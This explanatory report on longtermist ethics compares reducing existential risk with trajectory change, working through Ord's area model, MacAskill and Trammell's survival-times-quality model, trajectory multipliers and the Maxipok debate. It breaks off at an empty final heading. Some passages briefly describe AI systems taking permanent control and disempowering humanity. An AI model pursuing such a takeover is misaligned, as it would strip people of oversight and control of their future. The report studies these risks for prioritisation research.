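# Trajectory change and the value of reducing existential risk

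## Long-run trajectories, existential risk and trajectory change

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys nearly all the value that humanity's future could have had. People who want to protect the far future usually judge a project by how much it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe. Disasters that fall far short of this may also do lasting damage. Suppose a food programme prevents a famine that would have killed hundreds of millions of people but not ended humanity. Does the programme still change the far future, and should a funder count that change when comparing the programme with work against extinction?

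The programme could matter for the far future in two ways. The famine might raise the chance of extinction without directly causing it, by leaving a starving and divided world less able to withstand a later disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Or humanity might fully recover its numbers and wealth but have different governments and moral beliefs than it would otherwise have had, and some of that difference might never go away. A lasting difference of this kind, in a future where humanity survives, is a trajectory change.

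Nobody can know in advance which of these would happen, so the comparison has to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. Longtermism, the moral outlook behind most of this work, gives great weight to lasting effects on the far future, even when the chance of bringing them about is small. Longtermists often state the cost-effectiveness of work against extinction as a price per unit of risk removed, commonly the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. For example, a hypothetical project that costs $200 million and lowers the probability of extinction this century from 2.00% to 1.98% removes two basis points at $100 million each. Judged by this measure alone, a famine programme that doesn't change that probability does nothing for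 the far future.

### The value of the future as an area

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, offers a picture that puts both kinds of effect on one scale. Draw a graph with time along the bottom and, on the vertical axis, the value of humanity at each moment, *v*(*t*). For a classical utilitarian that height is the total happiness minus the total suffering at the time; other theories of value would fill it in differently. The curve runs from the present to the end of humanity's future, at time τ, and the area under it is the value of the whole future:

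V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average height of the curve, so the future can be more valuable by lasting longer or by being better while it lasts. An action replaces one curve with another, and the action's value is the area between them, counted as negative where the new curve is lower.

The famine shows why it matters so much how long a change lasts. Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity has a million years ahead of it, about the lifespan of a typical species, and that value would stay at today's level throughout. A famine that halved the value of one decade and then left no trace would lose five years' worth of value. If it also made every later year worse by one part in 100,000, that would add a further loss of ten years' worth, twice the loss from the decade itself. On the same assumptions, removing one basis point of extinction risk is worth 100 years in expectation. But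 if the small worsening faded after a thousand years, the further loss would shrink from ten years' worth to less than four days' worth.

The picture rests on assumptions that not everyone accepts. It must be possible to quantify value, at least roughly, and add it up, and each bit of value must belong to a particular time. Many views in population ethics (the part of ethics concerned with how many people there should be, and how well off) meet these conditions, but a view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not. Ord also gives later benefits the same weight as earlier ones, whereas economists often discount them. Nick Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) defends equal weighting with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or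 110 years later. A discount rate of 5% a year makes the earlier injury more than a hundred times as bad as the later one, which is hard to believe when the injuries are identical. The curve also leaves out parts of morality that do not concern value, such as rules against certain acts, and a funder would have to weigh those separately.

Ord compares reducing existential risk with improving the future. He supposes that a catastrophe would come soon, if at all, and would leave the future worth approximately nothing. Raising the chance of avoiding it from 80% to 81% then multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every moment of the future 1.25% better, one of four idealised changes to the curve that he analyses, would do as much good. Neither the length of the future nor its average value affects this comparison, because the value of each action is proportional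 to both.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lesser disasters

Extinction, the death of every human being, is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but either can happen without the other.

An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. *Introducing Better Futures* (William MacAskill, 2025) lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as a catastrophe to avoid. If AI systems with worthless goals took permanent control, people might survive for a very long time with no say in what happened, while nearly everything humanity could have achieved became impossible. Extinction also need not be an existential catastrophe. If *Homo sapiens* gradually gave way to descendants of another kind, whose lives were at least as good as ours and who carried on whatever was worth carrying on, value would not fall when the last human died. Beckstead allows for this case by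 using "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have. MacAskill observes in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's chapter, that whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on that definition, since someone who reserves "humanity" for our species could still call it one. MacAskill and Guive Assadi also hold, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

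How much value must be lost for a disaster to count as existential is partly a matter of convention. Ord suggests that an existential catastrophe could leave at most about a tenth of the future's value. He considers that close enough to zero to treat it as zero, which overstates the benefit of preventing such a catastrophe by about a tenth of the future's value.

A sub-extinction catastrophe, such as the famine in the opening question, kills very many people but leaves humanity able to continue. Under this definition, the curve could afterwards rejoin its old path, run lower permanently, or conceivably run higher, if the survivors built better institutions than the ones they lost. MacAskill's series *Better Futures*, which the 2025 essay introduces, lists preventing sub-extinction catastrophes among the ways to steer the long-run trajectory.

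### Bostrom's argument and Beckstead's reply

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill name Beckstead's thesis and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's article *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as forerunners of their position. Bostrom came to existential risk by considering what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could sustain about 10¹⁰ people around each. That would be 10²³ people alive at once, so humanity forgoes more than ten trillion lives for each second it delays settling those stars. For a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, it seems to follow that nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

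Bostrom concluded instead that utilitarians of this kind should simply minimise existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could hasten or delay settlement by years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it. He therefore thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He did not claim as much for every moral view. Some people might care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway, and expect none of them to live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom thought it comparable in scale with world poverty and disease.

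His calculation compares safety with speed and takes almost no account of how good future lives would be, since he needed only to assume that they would be worth living. Beckstead's 2013 reply starts from that gap. He agreed that the far future matters overwhelmingly. He gave humanity a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, and then a 1% chance of going on from there to 100 trillion, which makes its expected duration at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years. But this reduction is valuable only because it raises the expected value of the whole future by a fraction, and other things might do that too. A persistent change in values or social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better without preventing any catastrophe. Beckstead granted that averting a catastrophe would be a bigger success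 than making one of these small changes, but the small change might be much easier to bring about, and he saw no clear reason to expect existential risks to deserve more attention.

He had in mind events that could easily not have happened. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his work mainly made light bulbs available sooner. The United States Constitution, by contrast, could have been quite different, and it became hard to alter once it was in force. Beckstead's reply also covers unintended effects. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, then the people whom the child goes on to help, and so on, and he thought it possible that these indirect effects outweigh the immediate benefit. By the same reasoning, a famine programme might do most of its good, or most of its harm, through consequences that its managers never see.

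In a later post, Beckstead set out the disputed argument as a series of premises and showed where he would change it. It starts from the premise that humanity's future influence is astronomically great, and infers that maximising humanity's long-term potential matters most. In the standard version, the next premise is that some of our actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount, and the conclusion is that which action is best depends mainly on the effect on existential risk. Beckstead replaced "existential risk" with "development trajectory" in both that premise and the conclusion. The revised argument also relies on weaker assumptions about population ethics. Many philosophers doubt that it is good to bring extra people into existence, and for them extinction may not be so great a loss. But few of them would be indifferent to a community that uses up its resources,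 lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves many centuries of people much worse off, even if that choice also changes who is born, so that no particular person is made worse off.

The reply succeeds as an objection to Bostrom's conclusion, because "the far future matters most" does not entail "minimise existential risk". It is less useful to someone deciding how to spend money, because Beckstead did not estimate how large the smaller changes are likely to be. He also admitted that many of them are impossible to foresee, just as no one at the time could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. His suggestions for bringing about good changes were therefore broad, such as better education and better political systems. He also thought that reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if we know very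 little about what that future will be like.

### Two meanings of "trajectory change"

Beckstead used "trajectory change" to mean any change in the path along which the world develops, and called preventing an existential catastrophe an extreme example. *Trajectory change*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, follows his usage and counts reducing existential risk as a trajectory change.

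In his comment on Ord's chapter, MacAskill distinguishes ensuring survival from positive trajectory change by the term each affects in the equation for the value of the future. Ensuring survival makes the future longer, and a positive trajectory change raises its average value. He separates them because a person's other beliefs may make one far more important than the other. For example, someone who expects the future to be worthless or worse has no reason to prolong it, while someone who expects any surviving civilisation to converge on the right moral views has little reason to try to improve its values now. He adds that the length of the future is close to binary, because humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or last for billions, whereas the future's average value could fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best. Thinking only about drastic losses therefore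 makes sense for length but not for average value.

In the 2025 essay he draws the line slightly differently. He groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as a failure to survive. A division by length would make it a failure of quality, because humanity might still have a very long future, though one of almost no value. He distinguishes avoiding futures worth roughly nothing from improving the ones that remain, and builds on this distinction a simple model that multiplies survival by quality.

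From here on, this report uses the terms as in that later division. Survival means that no existential catastrophe occurs this century, which requires more than some people being alive at the end of it. A trajectory change is a lasting change in the value of the future given survival. This sense is narrower than Beckstead's and avoids double counting. Suppose a grain reserve adds three units of expected value by making extinction less likely and two more by improving the futures in which humanity survives. In Beckstead's sense, its trajectory-change benefit is five. A funder who added that five to the three units already reported in a study of extinction risk would get eight, counting the same three units twice.

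Whether a benefit counts as improved survival or as trajectory change depends on its final effect, however indirect the route. Beckstead gives a rough calculation in which faster economic and technological development gets humanity through a dangerous century in 99 years instead of 100, makes a war between nuclear powers slightly less likely, and so lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If the expected future is 10 billion years long, that adds 100 years in expectation. A food programme might reduce extinction risk in a similar way by keeping economies growing, and that gain would count as improved survival. If the same programme kept a tolerant government from falling, and that government's norms shaped how people lived for as long as there were people, the gain would be a trajectory change.

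## Three ways a trajectory change can multiply the value of reducing risk

Separating survival from trajectory change lets a funder ask how much of a programme's value she misses by counting only its effect on survival. If the full value is five times the part she counts, she might call this a multiplier of five. But the claim that trajectory changes multiply the value of reducing risk could mean any of three things, and the numbers behind them differ enormously.

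Complementarity is the claim that a better future makes survival more valuable. Co-benefit is the claim that one action can raise both the chance of survival and the quality of the survivors' future. Conversion is an accounting method in which a disaster that humanity survives counts as a fraction of an existential catastrophe. All three are easiest to state in a model where the value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the quality of the future if humanity survives.

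### Survival times quality

MacAskill and Philip Trammell derive the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement to the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought. They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The expected value of everything after 2100 is then

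EV = P(survival) × EV(given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(given no survival)

If the future is worth nothing without survival, the second product disappears. Getting to 2100 doesn't guarantee lasting for the next billion years, however, so the remaining product needs another factor:

EV ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival later, given survival this century) × EV(given both)

This step ignores futures that end soon after 2100, because nearly all the potential value lies much further off. MacAskill and Trammell then assume that nothing we do now changes the middle factor. A factor that is the same for every option cannot affect which option is best, so they divide it out. What remains is

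V ≈ S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century, and F is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over how valuable the future might be, so a still better one remains possible. On their definition, humanity fails to survive if something all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. That is much stricter than Ord's threshold of about a tenth. If Ord's tenth is also a share of the best feasible future, a permanent dictatorship worth 5% of that future is an existential catastrophe for him but a poor kind of survival for MacAskill and Trammell. Work to prevent it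 would raise S on his definition and F on theirs.

MacAskill and Trammell admit that the line they draw between S and F is awkward. Some takeovers by AI systems or human coup plotters leave almost nothing of value and so lower S, while others leave something and lower F. Futures containing astronomical amounts of suffering also lower F, because F is an average over good and bad outcomes. MacAskill and Trammell assume that this average is positive. If it were negative, raising S would be harmful under the same equation.

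They also concede that we can probably affect survival in later centuries. For example, a treaty that keeps engineered pathogens under control might lower the risk in every century it lasts, and S × F would leave out most of that benefit. They expect that including these effects would strengthen their case for improving the future, since work to protect later centuries probably has more in common with raising F than with preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades.

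### The scale of the two problems

The model's best-known results compare the value at stake in S and in F. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future has 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point increases this to 8.1%, while raising F by one point increases it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each shortfall. S is 20 percentage points below its maximum and F is 90 points below. Closing 1% of the gap would raise S to 80.2% or F to 10.9%, and the increase in F would be worth 36 times as much. MacAskill makes the same comparison for solving each problem completely. Removing all existential risk this century would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much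 good as removing all the risk.

Both ratios vary greatly with the starting values:

| Survival (S) | Quality (F) | Gain from one point of F, relative to one point of S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in F, relative to 1% of the gap in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think the range from the top row to the bottom row is reasonable, and they lean towards the higher end. Allowing for their uncertainty, they estimate that the scale of the problem with F is about 100 times that of the problem with S.

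The first ratio is S/F, and the second is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S). Both are greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill observed that if F is 10% or less, F is the larger problem as long as existential risk is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. With F at 10%, the two ratios are 5 and 9 at an existential risk of 50%, but 2 and 2.25 at a risk of 80%. Some people also deny that intermediate values of F are realistic. And the larger problem may still be the worse one to work on if progress on it is harder or it already gets more attention.

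These ratios don't multiply the value of work that reduces existential risk. A shelter that lowers the risk of extinction by one basis point and has no effect on F has a value of 0.0001 × F. In the top row of the table, where F is 50%, that is 0.005% of the value of the best feasible future. In the bottom row, where F is 1%, it is 0.0001%, fifty times less. A low F makes improving the future look more important, but it also makes survival worth less. A funder who multiplied the shelter's benefit by 36 because F is a bigger problem than S would be crediting the shelter with improvements to F that it doesn't make.

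It also matters why F is low. Someone might lower her estimate of F because she has become more pessimistic about what survivors will do, and survival is then less valuable by her estimate. Or she might learn that the best feasible future is ten times better than she thought, while still expecting the same future. F would then fall to a tenth of its old value, but the shelter would do as much good as before, because only the best feasible future has changed.

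### Complementarity

Because S and F are multiplied, the value of increasing one is proportional to the other. If F is 10%, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.1% of the best feasible future. If F is 20%, it is worth 0.2%, so doubling the quality of the future doubles the value of protecting it. Raising S also makes increases in F more valuable, but the effect is smaller when S is already high. Going from 80% to 100% makes each point of F only 1.25 times as valuable.

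This does multiply the value of reducing risk, but it rarely affects what one donor should do. If an action changes both S and F, the change in value is

ΔV = F × ΔS + S × ΔF + ΔS × ΔF

Only the last term depends on doing both at once. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, and a donor raises each by 0.01 percentage points. The first two terms are then 0.001% and 0.008% of the value of the best feasible future. The interaction term is 0.000001%, or 1/9,000 of their sum. She could calculate the two benefits separately and add them with almost no error.

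For humanity as a whole, the interaction can be large. Solving the problem of survival alone would add 2% of the best feasible value and solving the problem of quality alone would add 72%, but solving both would add 92%. The extra 18% comes from futures that are both saved and improved. Complementarity can also matter to a donor because of other people's work. If she comes to expect others to raise F from 10% to 20%, she should double her estimate of the value of survival, whether or not she contributes to their work.

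MacAskill and Trammell argue that the option that most increases one factor is unlikely to be the one that most increases the product, so maximising S alone is very unlikely to be the best policy. This is correct, but a policy can miss the exact optimum and still come very close to it. How much a donor loses by considering only S depends on how much particular actions change each factor, which the form of the equation doesn't show.

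### Co-benefit

*Beyond Existential Risk* provides a way to work this out for one action at a time. In the notation of *Beyond Existential Risk*, x is the action and b is a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if one takes the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if one takes it and no such catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If the value of the future after a catastrophe is zero, the action is worth PxKx and the baseline PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb splits the difference between them into two parts:

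ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact, which is the added chance of survival multiplied by the value the future would have had anyway. They call Px(Kx − Kb) the trajectory impact, which is the improvement in the future given survival, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives. In the S × F model, Pb is the starting value of S and Kb is the starting value of F. Because the trajectory impact uses Px instead of Pb, it includes the small interaction term.

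The trajectory multiplier, m, is the total benefit divided by the existential impact:

m = 1 + trajectory impact / existential impact

An action that affects only survival has an m of 1. If m is 5, counting only the action's effect on existential risk captures a fifth of its long-run value.

The size of m depends on how large the trajectory impact is relative to the existential impact. Suppose, for example, that S is 80% and a food programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. It also takes one percentage point off the chance of a famine that would make the whole long-run future 5% worse if humanity survived. The existential impact is 0.0001 × F. Removing a 1% chance of a 5% loss raises F by 0.05%, so the trajectory impact is about 0.8 × 0.0005 × F, or 0.0004 × F. This is four times the existential impact, so m is about 5. If the famine would make the future only 0.5%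 worse, the trajectory impact falls to 0.00004 × F and m falls to 1.4.

F appears in both parts and cancels. Someone who thinks F is 10% and someone who thinks it is 50% would therefore agree about m in this example, although they would disagree by a factor of five about what the programme is worth. For the same reason, a low F does not by itself produce a high multiplier. What matters is the percentage by which the famine would worsen the future, and how much more the programme reduces the chance of famine than the chance of extinction. The next table keeps S at 80% and varies both:

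| Loss of future value if the disaster occurs and humanity survives | Disaster risk falls 10 times as much as extinction risk | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.5% | 1.04 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 0.05% | 1.004 | 1.04 | 1.4 |

The percentages in the first column are averages over every possible outcome of the disaster, including those in which its effects fade. Suppose a famine would create institutions that make the future 5% worse if they last forever, but they have only a one-in-ten chance of doing so. The expected loss is then 0.5%, and m is 1.4 instead of 5. Most of the disagreement about m is therefore about how long effects last.

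When a programme lowers extinction risk only by preventing a particular disaster, m is about 1 + L/p, where L is the expected percentage loss if humanity survives the disaster and p is the chance that the disaster ends in extinction. In the example, the famine would have to drive humanity extinct 1.25% of the time in worlds that would otherwise survive, since 1% × 80% × 1.25% is 0.01%. Dividing the 5% loss to surviving worlds by 1.25% gives 4, and adding 1 gives the multiplier of 5. A disaster that almost never leads to extinction can therefore have a very large multiplier, even if its effect on the surviving future is modest.

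A high m may therefore mean only that the existential impact is tiny. A project with an existential impact of 1 unit and an m of 5 has a total value of 5 units. A project with an existential impact of 10 units and an m of 1 is worth twice as much. If a famine programme has no effect on extinction risk, m is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero, but the programme may still do a great deal of good. Funders need to compare total benefit per dollar. The multiplier is useful mainly for correcting an existing estimate that covers only existential risk.

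### Negative multipliers

A trajectory impact can also be harmful. MacAskill and Assadi's main example is a case they call Strong World Government. In it, advanced bioweapons have enabled small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a powerful global government. Doing so would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

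Without the world government, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × K, where K is the value of the future if humanity survives. With it, the value is 1 × 0.95K. The existential impact is a gain of 0.01K and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05K. The net result is a loss of 0.04K, or about 4%, and m is −4. If the initial risk of extinction had been 5%, the two options would have been equally good, and above 5% the world government would have been better.

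The example is an objection to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours the world government. To test the rule more generally, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible total impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If they are right that many of the best actions fail this test, a donor who ranks actions by existential impact alone will sometimes overlook them.

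One reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the argument, objected that Maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb. Bostrom called it that "at best". A rule of thumb can survive a counterexample, because it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. A lock-in is an event that puts civilisation into a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The same reader suggested that most lock-ins with predictable effects on the far future would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. If so, permanent losses of 5% are uncommon, and for most actions m is close to 1. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent.

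The world government case shows that an action can lower existential risk and still do harm. It doesn't show how often this happens, since MacAskill and Assadi simply chose the 1% and 5% figures, but it is a reason not to assume that every trajectory impact is positive. Suppose the food programme in the earlier example prevented no famine and instead gave a government emergency powers that raised the chance of a permanent 5% loss by one percentage point. Its existential impact would be the same, but its trajectory impact would be negative, and m would be −3.

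### The value of the worlds that need saving

The existential impact uses the average value of surviving futures. MacAskill and Trammell argue that preventing a catastrophe is probably worth less than one would estimate from this average, because the worlds that need saving tend to be worse than others. A world that comes close to destroying itself is likely to have other serious problems too.

Their illustration has two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F averages 10% over the two states, and the risk averages 20%. Suppose someone learns that a catastrophe would have happened if she had not prevented it. The badly run state accounts for 19 points of the 20% average risk and the well-run state for only 1, so there is a 95% chance that she saved a badly run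 world. The expected value of what she saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of what the 10% average implied.

The gap is slightly bigger if F is strictly the average given survival. Well-run worlds survive more often, so they make up more than half of surviving worlds, and the average across all surviving worlds is 12%.

This can mislead anyone who calculates m. Suppose a project halves the risk in both states and changes nothing else. Survival rises from 80% to 90%, and the true gain is those ten points multiplied by 1.9%, or 0.19% of the best feasible value. The existential impact, calculated from the average of 12%, is 1.2%. The difference appears as a negative trajectory impact of about 1%, and m is 0.16. The project has made neither kind of world worse, but it has lowered the average by adding more badly run worlds. An analyst can avoid the mistake by calculating the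 benefit separately for each kind of world and then adding the results.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world at high risk of catastrophe may also be at high risk of threats or of suffering on an astronomical scale. On some moral views, saving such a world could be bad even if the future is good on average. Such a world also probably faces more danger in later centuries, which lowers the value of saving it once.

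They also give an argument in the other direction. No one knows how much an AI system could do with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as good as possible. If it could do far more than today's systems, AI is likely to become dangerous more quickly, which raises the risk of a takeover, but the future could also contain much more value for the same amount of computation. The worlds where AI poses the most risk would then also be the ones where survival could be most valuable. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less persuasive because they doubt that the two correlations are strong, but they say this is debatable.

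Survival is also less valuable if another civilisation might take humanity's place. A pandemic could kill every human and leave other animals unharmed, and the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that nonhuman life would eventually develop a civilisation. If the chance were 60%, and that civilisation were as good as ours, preventing the pandemic would be worth only 40% as much as it first seems. They also think there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did, so its resources might not all go to waste without us.

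All of this makes the existential impact smaller. If the trajectory impact stays the same, m rises while the total value falls. In the food programme with an m of 5, cutting the existential impact to a fifth would raise m to 21 and reduce the total value by 16%.

### Conversion

With conversion, an analyst estimates what fraction of the future's expected value would be lost if a disaster happened. The famine in the earlier example has a 1.25% chance of causing extinction and otherwise reduces the future's value by 5%, so the expected loss is 1.25% + 98.75% × 5%, or about 6.2%. On this accounting, sixteen such famines would be about as bad for the long-run future as one existential catastrophe.

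David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, has used this approach to value preparations for a failure of agriculture. An earlier version of his model counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover. *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) added two other ways a food crisis could damage the far future. It could make other catastrophes, such as totalitarianism, more likely, and it could lead to worse values in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans do. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared spending on such preparations with spending on AGI safety. Its scenarios included a loss of roughly a tenth of the world's agricultural output and a complete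 collapse of agriculture, and important estimates of the long-term damage came from surveys of researchers.

Converting effects to a common unit makes very different projects comparable. *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, a post on the EA Forum, measures the increase in humanity's future potential in basis points per billion dollars. It uses 3.95 basis points per billion as the standard that a new project has to meet. A $10 million food project would therefore need to raise future potential by about 0.04 basis points, whether by preventing extinction or by improving the future in some other way.

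MacAskill and Assadi's wider category of "grand challenges" also relies on a common scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines these as events around which people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. If S is 80% and F is 10%, a decision could reach that threshold by raising S to 80.08% or F to 10.01%.

A loss can be lasting even if no one's values or institutions change. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden found that, in standard population models, some interventions other than preventing extinction have persistent social benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. If a famine left the population permanently smaller, an analyst who thinks that additional good lives add value would have a reason to count the famine as a fraction of an existential catastrophe,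 even if the survivors' politics and morals were unchanged.

Conversion and co-benefit give the same total when they use the same inputs. Reducing the chance of the example famine by one percentage point is worth as much as reducing existential risk by five basis points. One of the five is an actual reduction in the risk of extinction, and the other four represent the better future that survivors can expect. Combining the two methods counts that better future twice. If a funder mistakes the programme's "five basis points" for a pure reduction in extinction risk and multiplies it by an m of 5, she will credit the programme with 25. Before applying any multiplier, she needs to know whether the original figure already includes the value of preventing disasters that humanity would survive.

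## How good the future would be if humanity survives

The food programme's multiplier of 5 depends on the assumption that a famine could make the whole future 5% worse without ruining it. Some people think lasting losses of this size hardly ever happen. They expect civilisations that avoid catastrophe to end up about equally good, in which case a trajectory change would make almost no difference to how good the future is.

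### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom's Maxipok rule depends on the concept of existential risk. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he says this concept is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many different futures are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously.

MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a premise they call Dichotomy. Under this premise, possible futures form two clusters, one worth little or nothing and the other worth a great deal, and nothing we do can move the future outside both clusters.

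If each cluster is a single point, every failed future is worth 0 and every successful one is worth K. An action can then change the probability of success but not the value of the future given survival, so its trajectory impact is zero and m is exactly 1. A famine could still do lasting harm by making a worthless dictatorship more likely. But that dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, so reducing its probability would count as existential impact.

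If the clusters have some width, m can be higher. Suppose successful futures range from 99% to 100% of K, and a famine would push the future from the top of that range to the bottom. The food programme's m would then be 1.8. If the famine lowered the future's value by only 0.01%, m would be 1.008. Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok therefore requires two more assumptions, neither of which MacAskill and Assadi dispute. The first is that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster, and the second is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

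In *How binary is longterm value?*, Grilo (2022) asked how the possible value of the future is distributed. He wrote that if it is roughly binary, the value of the future rises in direct proportion as the worst outcomes become less likely, so reducing existential risk seems particularly useful. If it is spread roughly evenly between the extremes, working on several kinds of trajectory change makes more sense.

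Dichotomy is different from the claim that survivors will do well. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that if survival very probably led to a near-best future, we would gain more from surviving and less from improving the futures in which we survive. MacAskill doubts that it would, and says in his introductory essay that a chance of survival above 80% and an F below 10% are close to his own views. But a low F doesn't refute Dichotomy, because the dispute is about whether anyone can change F. If every surviving civilisation ended up at 10% of the best feasible value and nobody could change that, F would be 10% and m would still be 1.

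Dichotomy seems implausible on its face. If one person gained permanent control of the world, the result could be anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. A defender of Dichotomy needs a reason to think outcomes in the middle of that range are very unlikely, and MacAskill and Assadi consider three.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. Convergence on a suboptimal outcome would also support Dichotomy, for instance if cultural evolution pushed every society towards the same arrangement.

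MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if moral knowledge were bound to motivate him, he could avoid acquiring it. They also doubt that evolutionary pressure would make a single kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand such pressures and be able to coordinate against them.

Great wealth might bring about convergence even among people who care only a little about morality. Economists call a person's utility quasilinear if it has the form

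U = f(x) + g(y)

where each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while extra units of y go on adding about the same amount. Let x be what she spends on herself and y what she spends on doing good, and suppose that U = ln(x) + y/1,000. With 1,000 units of wealth or fewer, she spends everything on herself. With a million, she still spends only 1,000 on herself, and 99.9% of her wealth goes to doing good. In a rich enough future, almost everyone with any desire to do good would spend nearly everything on it.

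This makes it likely that most resources will serve desires that are hard to satiate, but those desires needn't be moral. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. If many people want to be the richest person in the world, they will compete without limit, even though each would lose interest in more money once she was the richest. People's moral desires may also be mistaken. For example, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a civilisation that spends its wealth on endless temples to a favoured god.

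One reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that people with mistaken moral views might still converge. He distinguished people who want to do whatever is right from people who want some particular thing. Sharing information won't settle a disagreement between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows. But people who want to do what is right and are unsure what that is can pool their evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their beliefs will converge. Most futures run by such people would then be similar, whatever the truth about morality.

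The reply works best for people of goodwill who talk to one another. Agreement theorems also assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, and differences in those beliefs are a large part of ethical disagreement. The reply doesn't cover a dictator who avoids moral arguments, or anyone who strongly wants something else. Compromise might help in those cases. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, mentions the possibility that only some people hold the right moral view but bargain successfully with everyone else. For example, if most people cared about the solar system and a minority cared about distant galaxies, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. But threats and bad faith can undermine such bargains, so they make a near-best future more likely without making it inevitable.

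### An upper limit on value

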